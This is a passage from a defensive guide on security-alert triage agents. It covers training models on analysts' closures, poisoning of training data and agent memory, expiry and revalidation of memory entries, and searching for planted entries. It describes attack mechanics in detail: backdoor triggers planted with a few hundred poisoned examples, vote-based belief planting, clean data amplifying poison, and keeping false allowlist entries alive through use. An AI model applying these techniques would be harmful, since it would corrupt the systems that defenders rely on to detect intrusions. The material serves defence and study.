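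New evidence about a rule has to come from blind checks of some dismissed alerts. If analysts check a random 20 of the 400 each month and find nothing malicious, the upper limit on the malicious share is 14% after one month and about 1.2% after a year, assuming the mix of activity stays the same. They should still check every transfer to a new destination, because a sample this small would probably miss a single theft.

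## Deciding whether to train a model on analyst feedback

A team can also fine-tune a model on its closures, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case past alerts paired with analysts' verdicts. If those examples include the false closures on svc-backup, the model becomes more likely to dismiss similar transfers. A reviewer can read a written rule, even a wrong one, but fine-tuning leaves no written reason for the model's behavior.

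Training still has advantages. A small model trained on thousands of closures can learn patterns that no analyst has written down and apply them in seconds.

### Models trained on analysts' decisions

The best-documented example comes from Sophos, which monitors many customers' networks. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that predicts whether Sophos analysts would open an investigation into an alert. AACT combines many small decision trees and is not a language model. Its main inputs are percentages, such as the share of alerts in the same category, or involving the same account or host, that analysts investigated over the past 1, 7 and 30 days.

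In six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them before an analyst saw them. Its false negative rate was 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. To measure this rate, Sophos sent analysts a sample, drawn from every category, of the alerts AACT would otherwise have closed. Sophos also left AACT's closures out of later training data, which removed about 729,000 of 1.2 million alerts from one dataset.

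The sample can't reveal attacks that deceive analysts, because AACT's decisions are judged against their verdicts. Almost every incident behind a missed alert also raised other alerts that AACT handled correctly. Turcotte and colleagues traced the two exceptions to analysts' labelling errors.

The AACT paper rates deliberate attacks on the system as a low risk, because an attacker would have to keep producing activity that analysts label benign, and would more likely try to avoid detection. That may be true of most intruders, but an alert flood or a few weeks of harmless transfers would produce such activity, and an attacker could deliberately cause the kind of labelling error that has already made AACT miss two incidents.

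A false closure affects AACT's percentages within about five minutes, but it affects the decision trees only at the next training run. Customers report most labelling errors before then, so the percentages are more exposed to false closures. When an alert involves several entities, AACT uses the highest investigation rate among them, so a clean record for svc-backup can't offset the rate of a destination that analysts recently investigated. However, a destination with no history gets a rate of zero, the same as one that analysts have always cleared. AACT has a separate input for how recently the same kind of alert involved an entity, which may partly make up for this.

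*Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) compared three other models at an Indonesian telecoms operator. The training data contained 559,792 alerts from 270 days, and the test data contained 74,909 alerts from the next 90 days, all with analysts' verdicts. One model, an autoencoder, trained only on alerts that analysts had confirmed as benign. It learned to reconstruct these alerts and flagged any that it reconstructed badly. In the 32 groups of similar alerts that it ranked as most suspicious, only 0.7% were benign.

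That figure measures wasted analyst time, not missed attacks. It also depends heavily on one input, the SIEM's classification of each alert, which predicted the analysts' verdicts almost perfectly. Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend checking whether past verdicts had influenced that classification, because if they had, the models could be reproducing old biases.

An autoencoder of this kind is especially vulnerable to false benign closures, because it treats everything in its training data as normal. If analysts had cleared the svc-backup thefts, later thefts could look normal too. The study didn't test this, but it did test the autoencoder and one other model, without retraining, at a government health agency with a different SIEM. Both did slightly worse than guessing, largely because the two systems' data fields didn't match. A company therefore can't assume a model trained elsewhere will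 work on its alerts.

### Which products train and which retrieve

Torq's Reflex seems to be the only product whose vendor clearly describes training a separate model on one customer's decisions. The others either train on many customers' data together or store feedback as text and retrieve it.

| Product | What it does with analysts' decisions | Whose decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Torq Reflex | Retrains a model | One customer's |
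| Sophos AACT | Trains a shared model, with live percentages for each customer | All customers' |
| Rapid7 AI Alert Triage | Uses a model that Rapid7's monitoring service trained and tested | The service's, worldwide |
| Torq Recall | Retrieves past cases | One customer's |
| Dropzone AI, Microsoft's triage agent | Store reasons or lessons and retrieve them | One customer's |
| Intezer Org Brain | Writes conclusions to memory | One customer's |
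| Elastic's own agents | Read the last 30 days of closures | Elastic's own SOC |

Rapid7 (2025) says it trained its model "across trillions of alerts worldwide", which suggests a single customer's closures have little influence on it. In AACT, a customer's own closure rates had more effect on predictions than the rates across all customers, so false closures would mostly harm the customer that made them.

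A vendor that only retrieves closures today could start training on them later. Customers should ask the vendor to confirm in writing whether it uses their closures in any training run and whether it can restore an earlier model.

### Accuracy, cost, inspection and repair

No published test seems to compare readable entries with fine-tuning on the same closures, so it is unclear which is more accurate. Fine-tuning should do better where the pattern is spread over many cases and hard to put into words. Entries should do better when triage criteria change, because an analyst can add an entry the same day, while a fine-tuned model follows the old criteria until someone retrains it. Chen and colleagues consider changing criteria a more fundamental problem than staff shortages.

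The difference in computation is easier to estimate. AACT scores an alert in about 3 seconds, compared with about two and a half minutes for the agents in *CORTEX*. But AACT only predicts what analysts would decide, while the *CORTEX* agents search for evidence. Retrieval also adds text to every case. If an agent handles 20,000 alerts a day and reads ten 100-token entries with each, it processes an extra 20 million tokens a day. Fine-tuning avoids those extra tokens, but each new version has to be trained and tested.

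| | Readable entries | Model based on closure rates, such as AACT | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect it | Anyone with access to the store | Analysts can see which rates raised or lowered a score | Nobody can read the weights, so people have to test the model |
| When a correction takes effect | At the next alert | Within minutes for the rates, after retraining for the trees | After retraining |
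| How to undo poisoning | Delete the entry and anything derived from it | Correct the closures and retrain | Retrain from a clean version |

### Planting a belief with votes

*LLM Hypnosis* tested an attacker who can only send prompts to a language model and vote on its answers. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with either a true statement or a false one. The attacker then upvotes the false reply and downvotes the true one, and the operator later trains the model on everyone's votes.

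In the main test, 200 of 2,000 training records came from the attacker and concerned an invented animal called a wag. When asked to choose between two statements, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before training and 65% afterwards. Diluting the poisoned records didn't help much. With 100 poisoned records about false financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time, up from 34% before training.

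The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. With 5,000 poisoned records out of 10,000, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the programs the model wrote after training on 200 poisoned records. A second training method, DPO, also produced a much smaller effect, about 11%, in two-choice questions.

A triage verdict is a choice between a few labels, so the two-choice results are more relevant to closures. False closures may also be more effective than votes. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* had to get the model to produce the false statement in an artificial conversation. A false closure puts the wrong label directly on the kind of alert the attacker cares about. When the researchers put direct examples of the false statement into the training data, the model chose it in 97% of two-choice questions and wrote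 it in 93% of its own answers.

The ordinary training records were unrelated to wags. Honest closures about similar transfers could contradict the false ones. The main results also come from one small model with seven billion weights.

### Why the number of poisoned records matters

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to attack a larger model. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch and tried to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after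 the phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

This experiment is very different from training on closures because the models learned from general text and the attacker wanted gibberish, not a plausible verdict. The same paper's fine-tuning tests are closer to training on closures. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer in German whenever a question contained a trigger. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time once the training set had between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether it had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

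The trigger was a string of Latin-sounding words that no honest example contained. The attacker's address in the svc-backup case could be just as distinctive if nobody else in the company uses it. But an account name or a common program would also appear in honest closures with the opposite label, so the attacker would probably need more false closures.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. In another GPT-3.5 test, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20 as the researchers raised the learning rate. An attacker may therefore succeed with fewer than 250 examples, or fail with 250.

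### How clean closures can strengthen the poison

Adding clean data can make an attack work better. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists to the training data, written for other users by a model without that instruction, the second model gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

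Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task (continuing a list) with the trigger (Michael). A model that sees only these can't tell which of the two goes with German, and training tends to favour the task. Clean examples of the same task without German leave Michael as the better explanation. They express this in a simple formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the share of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present. n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Because the researchers chose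 these constants to illustrate the pattern, the good match with the experiment doesn't confirm the formula.

The experiment most like false closures used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The rest of the training data contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network misread 9.8% of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when they had the patch. That rose to 60.5% when the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. With either training set, the network read almost all new images of 0 to 4 that had the patch as 7.

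If triage models behave the same way, false closures of alerts about svc-backup's transfers could make a model dismiss further transfers to the attacker's address, even without clean data. Honest closures of alerts about transfers to other addresses could then teach the model that the attacker's address itself is the sign of a harmless alert. The model might then dismiss other alerts that involve the address, such as one about a malware download. A SOC's training data would contain many such contrasting examples, because alerts from the same detection rule look much alike.

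Nobody seems to have tested this on security alerts, and the experiments used only the digit network and two small language models. Still, the finding means that a team that trains a test model only on suspicious closures may see no effect and wrongly conclude that the closures are harmless. The team should test them as part of the full training set.

### Whether further training removes the poison

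Further training on clean data can weaken a poisoned model's backdoor, but the size of the effect varies widely. Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Training it afterwards on up to 100,000 harmless examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. When they continued another model's general training on clean text, the backdoor faded only slowly.

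Examples that directly contradict the planted behaviour work faster. To retrain models that had learned to switch to German, the researchers used German questions with English answers. About 100 of these cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. On a smaller model, 2,000 brought it close to zero. They also cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

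These results are consistent with the findings that clean data strengthens poison, because Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned data, while Souly and colleagues trained on clean data after the poisoned data. A SOC that keeps training on new closures doesn't exactly match either setup, because those closures may repeat the false belief, especially if the poisoned model influences analysts.

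Corrective training also requires the team to know what to correct. Once it knows that svc-backup's transfers to a certain address were thefts, it can fix those labels and retrain from a clean model. Unlearning methods, which try to remove the influence of particular records without full retraining, have the same requirement. There seems to be no published test of unlearning on a triage model. With only tens of thousands of cases, unlearning would save little time, since full training is already quick (AACT's run takes about 26 minutes).

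### 250 closures in two weeks

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 20,000 closed cases, and an intruder gets 250 false or misleading benign closures into the set, or 1.25% of the data. To do this over two weeks, the intruder would need to generate about 18 alerts a day. If the intruder spreads them evenly over three detection rules, each rule gets about six extra alerts a day, which might not trigger a warning set at seven.

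The overall percentage doesn't show how concentrated the poisoned cases are. If 1,000 of the 20,000 cases concern transfers to outside addresses and all the poisoned ones are among them, a quarter of the model's training cases on such transfers come from the intruder. A reviewer who opens 100 of the 20,000 cases at random has a 72% chance of seeing at least one poisoned case, but it will probably look like an ordinary case closed as benign.

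If all 250 alerts came from one laptop, counting them once, as with floods, would leave one training record. Nobody has shown that 250 false closures are enough to poison a triage model, but the fine-tuning experiments make it plausible.

### When and how to train

Most teams should keep feedback in readable entries, because people can inspect and delete those. Training makes sense when there are too many alerts for an agent to investigate each one and the team is able to test every version of the model. At first, the trained model should only rank alerts, not close them. Ranking is safer than closing only if someone also reviews the alerts at the bottom of the list, or at least a sample of them.

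1. **Freeze and version the data.** Save an exact copy of each training set, and record who closed each case, when, and whether they had seen the agent's verdict. Leave out the kinds of closure that an agent should never learn from, such as one-click acceptances. Wait about 30 days before using a closure, so that people have time to report errors. Records also need screening for signs of deliberate poisoning.

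2. **Hold out cases with independent labels.** Ask experts who didn't close the original cases to label a separate test set, using evidence from outside the case. Include confirmed attacks and red team exercises. The test cases should be newer than the training data, as Ndichu and colleagues recommend for alert filters, because a random split gives the model information about the future. Even if the model escalates all of 59 attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%.

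3. **Test suspected triggers.** List the accounts, addresses, domains and programs that became common in benign closures since the last version. Insert each into copies of known attacks and compare the results. If the model escalates 48 of 50 thefts to an unfamiliar address but only 20 when the destination is the suspected one, that address is acting as a trigger. Include other types of alert, because the effect may have spread. This test can't find a trigger that nobody thought to list.

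4. **Compare with the previous model.** Run both versions on the same month of alerts and have analysts read every alert that the old version would escalate and the new one would dismiss. If many involve the same account or address, train another version without the closures that mention it. A large change in the verdicts means that the model depends on those closures, and someone should confirm them before release.

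5. **Keep a clean version to return to.** Store the original model, each later version and the matching data where neither the agent nor its analysts can change them. Start each training run from the original model, because poison in last month's weights would otherwise carry over. The original needs checking too: Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned model files can trigger malicious actions, including running an attacker's code. After a poisoning, return to the newest version whose training data predates the first false closure, correct the labels and retrain. Until the new version passes these tests, people should review the alerts that the poisoned model would have closed.

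## Setting expiry dates and rechecking what was learned

A readable entry can have an expiry date, unlike a belief held in model weights. Some false entries will pass every check before they are stored, and true ones go out of date when a contract ends or an address changes owners. An expiry date limits how long either kind can affect verdicts.

### How long entries last

Lifetimes vary widely between products, according to AWS's *Suppression rules in GuardDuty*, Elastic's *Add and manage exceptions*, and documentation from Microsoft, GitHub and the security company WithSecure. GuardDuty is Amazon's threat detection service for its cloud, and GitHub's Copilot Memory stores what programming agents learn about a code repository.

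| Product | What it keeps | When an entry stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic's own agents | Past closures | After 30 days |
| Microsoft's triage agent | Lessons | When a Security Administrator rejects the lesson |
| GuardDuty | Suppressions | When somebody deletes the rule |
| WithSecure | Suppressions | When somebody disables the rule. Reminders appear after 30 and 90 days without an update |
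| Elastic rule exceptions | Exclusions | On an optional expiry date |
| Microsoft Defender for Cloud | Suppressions | On an optional expiry date |
| Microsoft Defender for Office 365 | Allowlist entries for email senders | 45 days after last use by default, or on a date at most 30 days ahead |
| GitHub Copilot Memory | Facts and preferences | After 28 days without use |

The lack of an expiry date is a particular problem for the triage agent's lessons because Microsoft lets administrators manage them only one at a time. A team with 200 doubtful lessons has to either reject each one individually or remove the agent, which deletes all its feedback, including the sound lessons.

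A GuardDuty rule that hides findings can remain in place after the evidence for it is gone. AWS keeps hidden findings for 90 days, so someone reviewing a two-year-old rule can see only what it hid in the last three months. GuardDuty also leaves out hidden findings when it pieces together multi-stage attacks, so an outdated rule can stop it from recognising a larger intrusion.

Elastic lists expired exceptions separately from active ones, which helps reviewers. But its steps for adding exceptions that also apply on protected computers don't include setting an expiry date, at least in a guide it no longer updates.

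Nobody seems to have published a count of out-of-date exclusions in working SOCs. The best measurements come from SigmaHQ's public detection rules, whose maintainers seldom remove exclusions. Thijs Lecomte, a consultant who leads a SOC team, writes in Practical 365 that reviewers often find that the excluded behaviour has changed or that the machine or user no longer exists. This is one practitioner's experience, but it is unsurprising, given that most products leave people to remove exclusions themselves.

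### Why entries pile up

Adding an exclusion stops the noise the same day, but removing one has no visible benefit if all goes well. If it goes badly, a stream of alerts returns and colleagues will blame whoever removed the exclusion. The person who knew why it was added may also have left. If nobody remembers why svc-backup has an exclusion, the easiest choice for each analyst is to leave it alone.

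An expiry date reverses this, because the entry disappears unless somebody acts. The people who depend on the entry then push for it to last longer. Bennett (2025), in *Avoid the Expiration Date of Allow entries in the tenant allow/block lists*, complained on Microsoft's support forum about having to recreate an entry for the document-signing service DocuSign every 45 days. Each time the entry lapsed, staff stopped receiving DocuSign's emails. Bennett also explained that Microsoft's filter blocks these emails because many attackers use DocuSign for phishing.

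Microsoft has loosened several of its expiry limits. Email allow entries once typically expired after 30 days. Microsoft then began to extend them by another 30 days if its filter hadn't yet learned from them, and in 2024 it added an option for entries to expire 45 days after their last use. Microsoft first capped suppression rules in what is now Defender for Cloud at six months, but it now lets them run without a time limit. *Automatically Extend Multiple Suppression Rules on Security Alerts* (BojanMagusic1, 2021) offered customers a way to extend many rules at once. These changes save customers work, but they also let a false entry last longer.

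### How many bad entries are active

If bad entries arrive at a steady rate and each has the same lifetime, the number active at any time is about:

active bad entries = bad entries added per month × lifetime in months

If an agent's memory gains two bad entries a month and each expires after 30 days, about two are active at any time. With a 90-day lifetime, about six are active. Without expiry or review, 24 bad entries accumulate after one year and 48 after two.

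Even mediocre reviews limit how many bad entries accumulate, if they are done regularly. Suppose entries never expire, but reviewers check all of them every three months and catch half of the bad ones. The number of bad entries eventually settles into a cycle, rising to 12 before each review and falling to six after it.

Expiry doesn't prevent the first theft, because a false entry about svc-backup that lasts 30 days still covers 30 nightly transfers, and the intruder may need only one. But an intruder who wants to use the account for a year has to plant the entry about 12 times, and each attempt gives somebody another chance to notice.

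### Ranking the reviews by risk

Rechecking 600 entries every 90 days means about seven a day, or nine per working day. At 10 minutes each, that takes about an hour and a half of every working day. Analysts with a full queue will probably start approving entries unread, so the team should spend the time where a mistake would do most harm. For example:

| Type of entry | Number | Recheck every | Checks per day |
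|---|---|---|---|
| Leads the agent to dismiss alerts, and trusts an outside address or rests on text that an outsider could write | 60 | 30 days | 2 |
| Leads the agent to dismiss other alerts | 180 | 90 days | 2 |
| Only describes systems, such as which team owns a server | 360 | 360 days | 1 |

This schedule takes five checks a day instead of seven and covers the riskiest entries three times as often. The team should sort entries by fixed criteria like these, not by a language model's risk rating, because an attacker can word an entry to sound harmless.

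### Four ways to let an entry lapse

An entry can expire **by age**, a fixed time after the agent first stored it. An attacker can't easily influence this date, but accurate entries expire too. An entry derived from others should keep the earliest expiry date among its sources. Suppose entries last 30 days, and the agent uses a false entry on its 29th day to dismiss a transfer, then stores that dismissal as a new case. If the new case gets its own 30 days, the false belief outlasts the original entry, and the agent could keep renewing it this way indefinitely.

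An entry can expire **through lack of use**, when the agent hasn't needed it for a while. This removes clutter, and it can remove dormant memories like those that Pulipaka and colleagues planted, if nothing triggers them first. It doesn't remove a false entry that the agent uses every night.

**By gradual loss of weight.** The entry's trust score falls with age, as an account's can, and the agent ignores the entry once the score drops below a threshold. With a half-life of 30 days, a threshold of 0.5 and a starting score of s, the entry lasts:

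days = 30 × log₂(s / 0.5)

An entry with a starting score of 1.0 lasts 30 days, and one with a score of 0.6 lasts about eight. This works well if the starting score reflects how accurate the entry is, but if it reflects how convincing the text sounds, more convincing false entries will last longer.

**Expiry by event** means that the entry lapses when something it depends on changes, such as the account's owner, the backup software or the registration of the outside domain. WithSecure gives the example of a tool that a company has stopped using. If the tool reappears, an intruder may be using it, but the old suppression still hides it.

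Lecomte describes making this kind of choice about an exclusion for a customer's nightly backup, which had set off an incident every night. Including the software's version number would have made the exclusion lapse at the next upgrade. Lecomte left it out to avoid having to fix the exclusion constantly, and relied on periodic reviews to catch changes, recommending one every three months. That is reasonable if the reviews take place. Otherwise, including the version number is safer, because the exclusion will lapse after an upgrade even if everybody has forgotten about it.

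Expiry by event reacts fastest to real changes, but the agent has to learn of them. The attacker's address may go years without any change, so entries that expire by event also need an age limit.

### How use keeps a false entry alive

Renewing an entry whenever the agent uses it keeps useful entries and lets unused ones expire. But an attacker can often control when the agent uses a false entry, and so keep it from expiring.

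Microsoft's email allowlist can remove an entry 45 days after its "last used" date, which records when the entry last overrode the filter's verdict. *Automate Tenant Allow/Block List entries* (SehrishKhan, 2024) gives the example of an entry created on 1 July for a sender that the filter classifies as malicious through 29 July. Each email from the sender up to then updates the date. From 30 July the filter classifies the sender as clean, so the date stops changing and the allowlist removes the entry on 12 September.

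The design suits a supplier whose mail the filter misjudges, because the entry lasts until the filter learns to classify that mail correctly. But if an administrator was tricked into allowing an attacker's domain, and the filter correctly identifies its mail as malicious, each malicious email renews the entry. The attacker can keep the entry active by sending one email every 44 days.

The entry about svc-backup would be even easier to keep alive, since each night's theft counts as a use. Use should therefore never extend an entry's life past a fixed limit, though lack of use can shorten it. For example, an entry could lapse after 28 days without use, and after 90 days in any case unless somebody has revalidated it.

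GitHub's rule is safer than renewing an entry on use alone, because the 28-day timer may reset only when Copilot has both used the entry and successfully validated it. The rule's safety therefore depends on how good the validation is.

### Experiments on ageing memories

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that included giving memory entries less weight as they aged. Their agent answered questions from hospital records and shared one memory among all its users. The attacker, an ordinary user, added false notes to normal questions, claiming that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number. The researchers expected old poisoned entries to lose trust and the memory to recover on its own.

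Tests of the defence with two models did not show whether ageing works. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 proposed entries, so the memory stayed empty and nothing could age. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, including 54 malicious ones, and gave each the maximum trust score of 1.0. In a simulation of the filter that agents would apply when reading the memory, a threshold of 0.5 removed none of the 82.

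The second run shows why the starting score matters more than the rate of decay. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) also found that attackers can earn high trust with confident wording. It proposes setting each entry's trust to the lower of its source's score and its content's score. A confident claim in a user-agent string would then get no more trust than the outsider who sent it.

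*MemoryDojo* gives better evidence on how poison fades, though it tested no expiry rule or other defence. Yang and colleagues planted one malicious text in an agent's first task and tracked its effects through up to 59 later tasks from different fields, such as banking and travel. In four of the five memory systems, the agent did what the attacker wanted less often as the tasks went on. In the fifth, Letta, the rate stayed at about 15%, even after more than 30 tasks. Letta has a core memory that it supplies in every session, so an instruction stored there doesn't compete with newer entries.

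At 20,000 alerts a day, a security agent could get through 60 cases in about four minutes. The poison in MemoryDojo probably faded because newer entries crowded it out, not because time passed, so the fading can't be converted into days. An entry about svc-backup might face little competition, because few other cases concern the same account and address. Entries that the agent reads in every case need the shortest lifetimes and the closest review.

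MemoryDojo also measured how often poison spread beyond its original entry. The researchers refined the attack texts for each memory system, then ran tasks within a single field. Of the later tasks that retrieved poison, 37% to 63%, depending on the system, retrieved at least one poisoned entry that the system had created or rewritten after the attack. If only the original entry had expired, the agent could still have read those later entries.

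In both studies, ordinary entries in memory weakened the attack. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' attack made GPT-4o-mini use the wrong patient's number in 62% of trials when the memory started empty, but in about 7% when it started with six harmless entries, two of them about the same patient. In MemoryDojo, adding about 50 earlier conversations to Letta's memory cut its retrieval of the poison from 56% of later tasks to 8%, and the agent never acted on it. Deleting too many sound entries may therefore give the remaining false ones more influence.

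### What counts as revalidation

Revalidation means checking a stored entry against current evidence before keeping it in use. The evidence has to be newer than the entry, come from a source independent of the original, and be capable of proving the entry false. Clicking "renew" meets none of these conditions. WithSecure's reminders have a similar weakness because they depend on when somebody last updated a rule, and WithSecure says it has no built-in way to verify that a rule still matches the detections it was meant for.

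GitHub (2026) describes an automatic check on the facts in Copilot's memory. Each fact cites the lines of code that support it, and the agent reads those lines in the current code before using the fact. If the lines contradict the fact or don't exist, the agent is supposed to store a corrected version. If they support the fact and the agent finds it useful, the agent stores it again with a new date. GitHub tested this by planting false facts that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents caught them in every test.

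Those cases were easy because the cited lines didn't support the false facts. The method also suits code particularly well, since rereading a program shows whether a claim about its contents is true, and only people with write access can change the program. Telemetry, however, can include text that an attacker wrote. The entry about svc-backup might cite the log line with the attacker's user-agent string. An agent that reread the line would find the same mention of an approved contract and renew the entry, even though it had confirmed only that the log hadn't changed.

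For svc-backup, a proper revalidation would go as follows:

1. Look up the account's current owner in the staff directory, not in the entry or the old case.
2. Find the backup job in the backup system's own schedule, and compare its destination with the address in the entry.
3. Check who controls that address now, and ask the owner of the contract whether the company still sends data there.
4. Look at the alerts the entry has affected since the last check. A sharp rise in their number or in the volume of data needs an explanation.
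5. Record the evidence, its source, the date and the person or software that checked it, then set a new expiry date.

Software can do the first two steps if the agent can read the directory and the schedule but not write to them. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues suggest a comparable check for their hospital agent, against a database that nobody can alter. The third step usually needs a person, because approval is a decision that may not be recorded in any system. The "Simulate" button in Defender for Cloud helps with the fourth step for suppression rules by counting the past alerts that a rule would have dismissed.

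If the check fails or nobody can complete it, the entry should lapse and the next matching alert should go to an analyst. The team should keep a copy where the agent can't read it, in case it's needed for a later investigation. Hiding an entry isn't enough; for example, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, asking an agent to forget a memory stored in GitHub's cloud only downvotes it, and users have to go to GitHub's settings to delete it permanently.

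### What short lifetimes cost

The main objection to short lifetimes is that most entries are true, so deleting them throws away useful knowledge. GitHub found that developers accepted 90% of the code changes its coding agent proposed when the agent had memory and 83% when it didn't. But the agents in that system check facts before using them, so a team can benefit from memory without giving up checking.

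Lapsed entries also create work. If all 600 entries lapsed after 30 days and each lapse led to one 10-minute investigation, analysts would spend 200 minutes a day relearning what those entries contained, or about 14% of the working time of a team of three. With a 90-day lifetime, it would be about 5%. A single short lifetime for all entries is therefore hard to justify, and the team should use the risk ranking to choose which entries get one.

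Automatic checks can further reduce analysts' work. If the directory and the backup schedule still support the entry that svc-dbcopy copies databases to backup01, the agent can renew the entry without asking an analyst. Analysts then spend their time on the entries that no trusted record can confirm, which are also the easiest for an attacker to fake.

Expiry dates should be spread out. If a team imports 600 entries on one day and sets them all to expire after 90 days, analysts will get a flood of alerts when they all expire at once. They would probably renew most of the entries in bulk, including any false ones.

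Entries that make the agent more suspicious shouldn't expire automatically, because an intruder could wait for a warning to expire. Microsoft's email lists mostly follow this principle by letting an administrator block a sender permanently but not allow one permanently. The exception is permission for spoofed senders, whose mail comes from a server that isn't authorised to use the address it shows. This permission never expires, so a team that uses it has to schedule its own reviews.

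## Searching for poisoned entries and repairing the damage

Scheduled rechecks can take months to reach a false entry, so a team needs a faster search when it has a specific reason to suspect poisoning. Suppose a threat intelligence service reports that the outside address in svc-backup's nightly transfers belongs to an attacker. The team must then find every entry that led the agent to dismiss those transfers, and every other alert those entries affected.

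### Preserving the evidence

The team should first stop the memory from changing by pausing new writes, consolidation, expiry and automatic clean-ups, because each can overwrite or delete the poisoned entries. It should then copy every store, including closing notes, suppressions, exclusions, watchlists and the agent's system prompt. It also needs the telemetry behind the entries, the agent's logs and a record of which model was in use. The agent can keep investigating alerts during the search, but people should confirm any dismissal that relies on memory.

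The most useful log lists the entries the agent read in each case, but not every agent produces one. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) distinguishes two designs. Some agents search their memory with a tool call, which is logged. In others, the surrounding software inserts memories into the prompt automatically, and a log of tool calls doesn't record this. Common telemetry standards define memory retrieval as its own event type, so a team can log it in both designs, but only if it sets up the logging before the attack. Otherwise, the best substitute is to rerun the old memory searches on the saved copy.

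Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general office assistant, records memory updates in the organisation's audit log. According to Microsoft, analysts can combine the MemoryUpdated field with other data in Defender and Sentinel to investigate incidents or build new alerts. A complete trail from the source content to the memory and its later influence is still a goal. In August 2026, Microsoft's roadmap listed keeping old versions of memory items as in development. Until then, an investigator may be able to see that a memory changed but not what it contained before.

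Microsoft's triage agent stores each verdict with the reasoning and evidence behind it, which helps a reviewer reconstruct a case. Its lessons are slower to check, because administrators have to open each one separately in the list that Microsoft's *Manage Security Copilot agents* describes. Checking 200 lessons at two minutes each would take nearly seven hours. The earlier phishing agent doesn't classify alerts that suppression rules cover, so a search limited to the alerts it closed would miss them.

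### Listing and ranking the entries

The next step is to list every entry that lowers suspicion. In the 600-entry example used to explain expiry dates, 240 entries lead the agent to dismiss alerts. The other 360 only describe systems and can wait.

The team then links each entry to its source event and its author. As with checks before storage, the author is whoever wrote the underlying text, not the agent that stored it. An entry with no traceable source belongs near the top of the list.

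Records of origin can also mislead. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested a defence that tracked the lineage of entries. Attacks still succeeded 47% of the time when summarising or repeating a claim had obscured where it came from. Cryptographic signatures prove that an authorised component wrote an entry, but not that the entry is true, as *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) notes. An intruder who takes over that component can sign false entries.

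*SMSR* (2026) proves that if a filter checks memories at retrieval but ignores their provenance, it can't guarantee any useful level of safety against an attacker who adapts to it.

A simple way to rank the entries is to multiply the number of alerts each one affected by a weight for weak provenance. In this example, the weight is 1 if a record that attackers can't write confirms the entry, 3 if it rests on analysts' statements or closures, and 10 if it rests on an outsider's text or has no traceable source.

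| Entry | Alerts affected in 90 days | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night-time transfers by service accounts are routine | 1,200 | 3 | 3,600 |
| svc-backup's transfers to the outside address are approved | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| svc-dbcopy copies databases to backup01 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| A certain server scans the network every Sunday | 13 | 3 | 39 |

The general rule ranks first because it affects so many alerts, even though its provenance is better than that of the false entry it came from. The weights are arbitrary, and an entry that the agent hasn't used yet would score zero. The team should therefore check every entry that marks an outside address as trusted, regardless of the entry's score.

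### Signs to look for

Four patterns can help the team find suspicious entries sooner:

| Sign | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Entries written during a known intrusion | Creation dates and the incident timeline |
| Many entries from one source | The original account, address or document behind each entry |
| Approvals with no matching change record | Entries that say "approved" or "scheduled", and the company's change records and contracts |
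| A suppression followed by new activity from the same account | The account's destinations, programs and data volumes before and after the rule took effect |

The timeline should start at the attacker's first known contact, not at the break-in, because the intruder sent the false label about svc-backup before getting in. To check a suppression, the team should compare telemetry from before and after it, since the alerts may no longer exist. If svc-backup sent 200 GB a night to backup01 before an exclusion and began sending another 40 GB elsewhere two days after it, the team should investigate that exclusion first. An honest mistake can produce any of these signs, so the team needs further evidence to decide whether somebody acted deliberately.

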